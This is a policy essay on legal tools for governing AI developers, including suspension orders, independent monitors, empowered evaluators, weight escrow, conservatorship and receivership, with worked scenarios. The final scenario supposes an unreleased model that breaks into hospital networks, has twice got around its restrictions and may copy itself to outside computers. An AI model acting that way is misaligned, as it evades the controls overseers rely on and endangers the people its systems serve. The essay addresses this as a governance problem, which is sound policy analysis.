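The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off two models lasted 18 days. The Commerce Department lifted it on June 30 after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (Outlook Business, 2026) reports the commerce secretary as saying that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on the release of future models.

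The company recovered its two models but accepted a government role in releases the order had never covered. A few days earlier, the government had let some "trusted" American organizations use one of the models. Sam Altman of OpenAI objected to officials "picking the customers". Measures short of conservatorship or receivership need limits too. A law could require each order to name one model and expire unless a judge extended it.

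An independent monitor is an outsider who has access to the company and reports to a court or regulator. Evaluators placed inside the company do similar work with closer access. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and OpenAI promised the same. *Who Can Say No?* calls this a good step, but such evaluators could only warn or publish. The paper proposes giving them independent funding, a fixed series of people to appeal to, and the power to stop a short list of actions, including starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting agents work outside a controlled environment.

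Evaluators with these powers could do much of what a safety conservator would do, as long as the managers obeyed them. The evaluators would also cost far less and alarm customers and staff less.

When a model's weights are in escrow, a trusted third party keeps a copy of them. Escrow cannot stop a dangerous system, but it could help keep the model running for customers who need it if the developer went bankrupt. Someone would also have to pay for the computing.

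| Measure | What it does well | When it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Order to suspend one model | Stops a public product within hours | The model is used inside the company, or copies have escaped |
| Independent monitor | Finds out whether the company is obeying | Managers ignore the findings |
| Evaluators with power to stop certain actions | Catch problems early and block a risky step | Managers lock them out, or the money runs out |
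| Weights in escrow | Keep a model available after a failure | Something has to be stopped |
| Conservatorship | Replaces managers who will not act | The company cannot survive, or engineers cannot fix the system |
| Receivership | Keeps services running until a sale | The owners should get the company back |

Congress is more likely to pass the measures near the top of the table. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), which compares AI laws up to June 2026, found that modest state measures close to what the industry already did had become law, while the strictest had failed. A takeover law might pass only after a disaster, when there would be little time to write careful limits, so having a draft ready would help.

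### A developer that runs out of money

Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a month and spends $2 billion. It pays $0.7 billion to run its models for customers, $0.9 billion for computing to train new ones, and $0.4 billion for staff and everything else. Investors have stopped lending, and its $1.5 billion in cash will last six weeks. Many hospitals use its models to write up patients' records and would need months to switch.

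This company loses money every month, so the best choice is a receiver with the power to set up a temporary successor company. Conservatorship would make sense if the company had a temporary problem, such as a lawsuit that had frozen its accounts, and would be profitable once the problem ended. Ordinary bankruptcy would be enough if customers could switch within days. The council that checks the trigger would confirm the insolvency and the danger to hospitals, and a judge would review its evidence.

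The receiver would move the models, customers and staff to the successor and leave the debts behind. It would cancel most of the training contracts, and the suppliers would join the other creditors. Monthly costs would fall to $1.1 billion. If revenue held steady, the successor would need $0.3 billion from the industry's fund over three months. If revenue fell by a quarter and costs stayed the same, it would need about $1.05 billion. Keeping everything going would cost $3 billion.

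The receiver would have to sell quickly, because the models would not be improving. New Consensus would have the federal committee that screens foreign investment automatically review any sale. The receiver would also need to determine who owned what, since customers may have adapted the models for their own use. According to Chafetz and colleagues, a company that adapts an AI model often controls its adaptations in bankruptcy.

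Suppose the largest rival bids $8 billion and a group of smaller companies bids $6 billion. A receiver with the FDIC's duties would have to take the higher bid. The law could let it choose the lower one to keep the market competitive. Creditors would then lose $2 billion for a public benefit, so the industry's fund should pay them the difference. If no acceptable buyer appeared before the term ended, the successor would give hospitals notice and close in an orderly way. The old shareholders would probably get nothing.

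### A solvent developer that refuses a safety order

Suppose that a profitable developer has $50 billion in cash. Its internal evaluators report that an unreleased model can break into hospital networks and has twice got around its restrictions. A federal official with the authority to issue safety orders tells the company to stop using the model until it fixes the problem. The managers refuse, saying that rivals are using similar models.

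A judge would first hear both sides and, if the order was lawful, fine the company until it obeyed. A fine of $10 million a day would take more than 13 years to use up the company's cash, so the managers might ignore it. If the judge doubled the fine every day, the daily amount would pass $10 billion on the eleventh day, which would be enough to make most boards comply. Founders who controlled the votes might still refuse, and the danger might be too urgent to allow eleven days.

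The judge could also appoint a monitor with the power to switch off that model. The company's safety staff may already agree with the order, and the monitor would give them legal cover to carry it out. This would probably be enough in most cases.

There is a case for conservatorship once the managers lock the monitor out or start moving the model to servers abroad. The conservator would switch off the dangerous model, remove the executives who had defied the court, and leave the other products and training runs alone. This would need no public money. A receiver would have nothing to do, since the company can pay its creditors.

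Control would end after six months at the latest, or sooner if evaluators independent of the conservator confirmed that the engineers had contained the model and that new management had accepted the order. If the founders still held most of the votes, they could reappoint the same executives, so the judge would need to bar those executives for a time.

If the managers are right about their rivals, the official should issue the same order to all the companies, because taking over one would punish it without removing the danger. If the model had already copied itself to computers elsewhere, a conservator could only help search for the copies.
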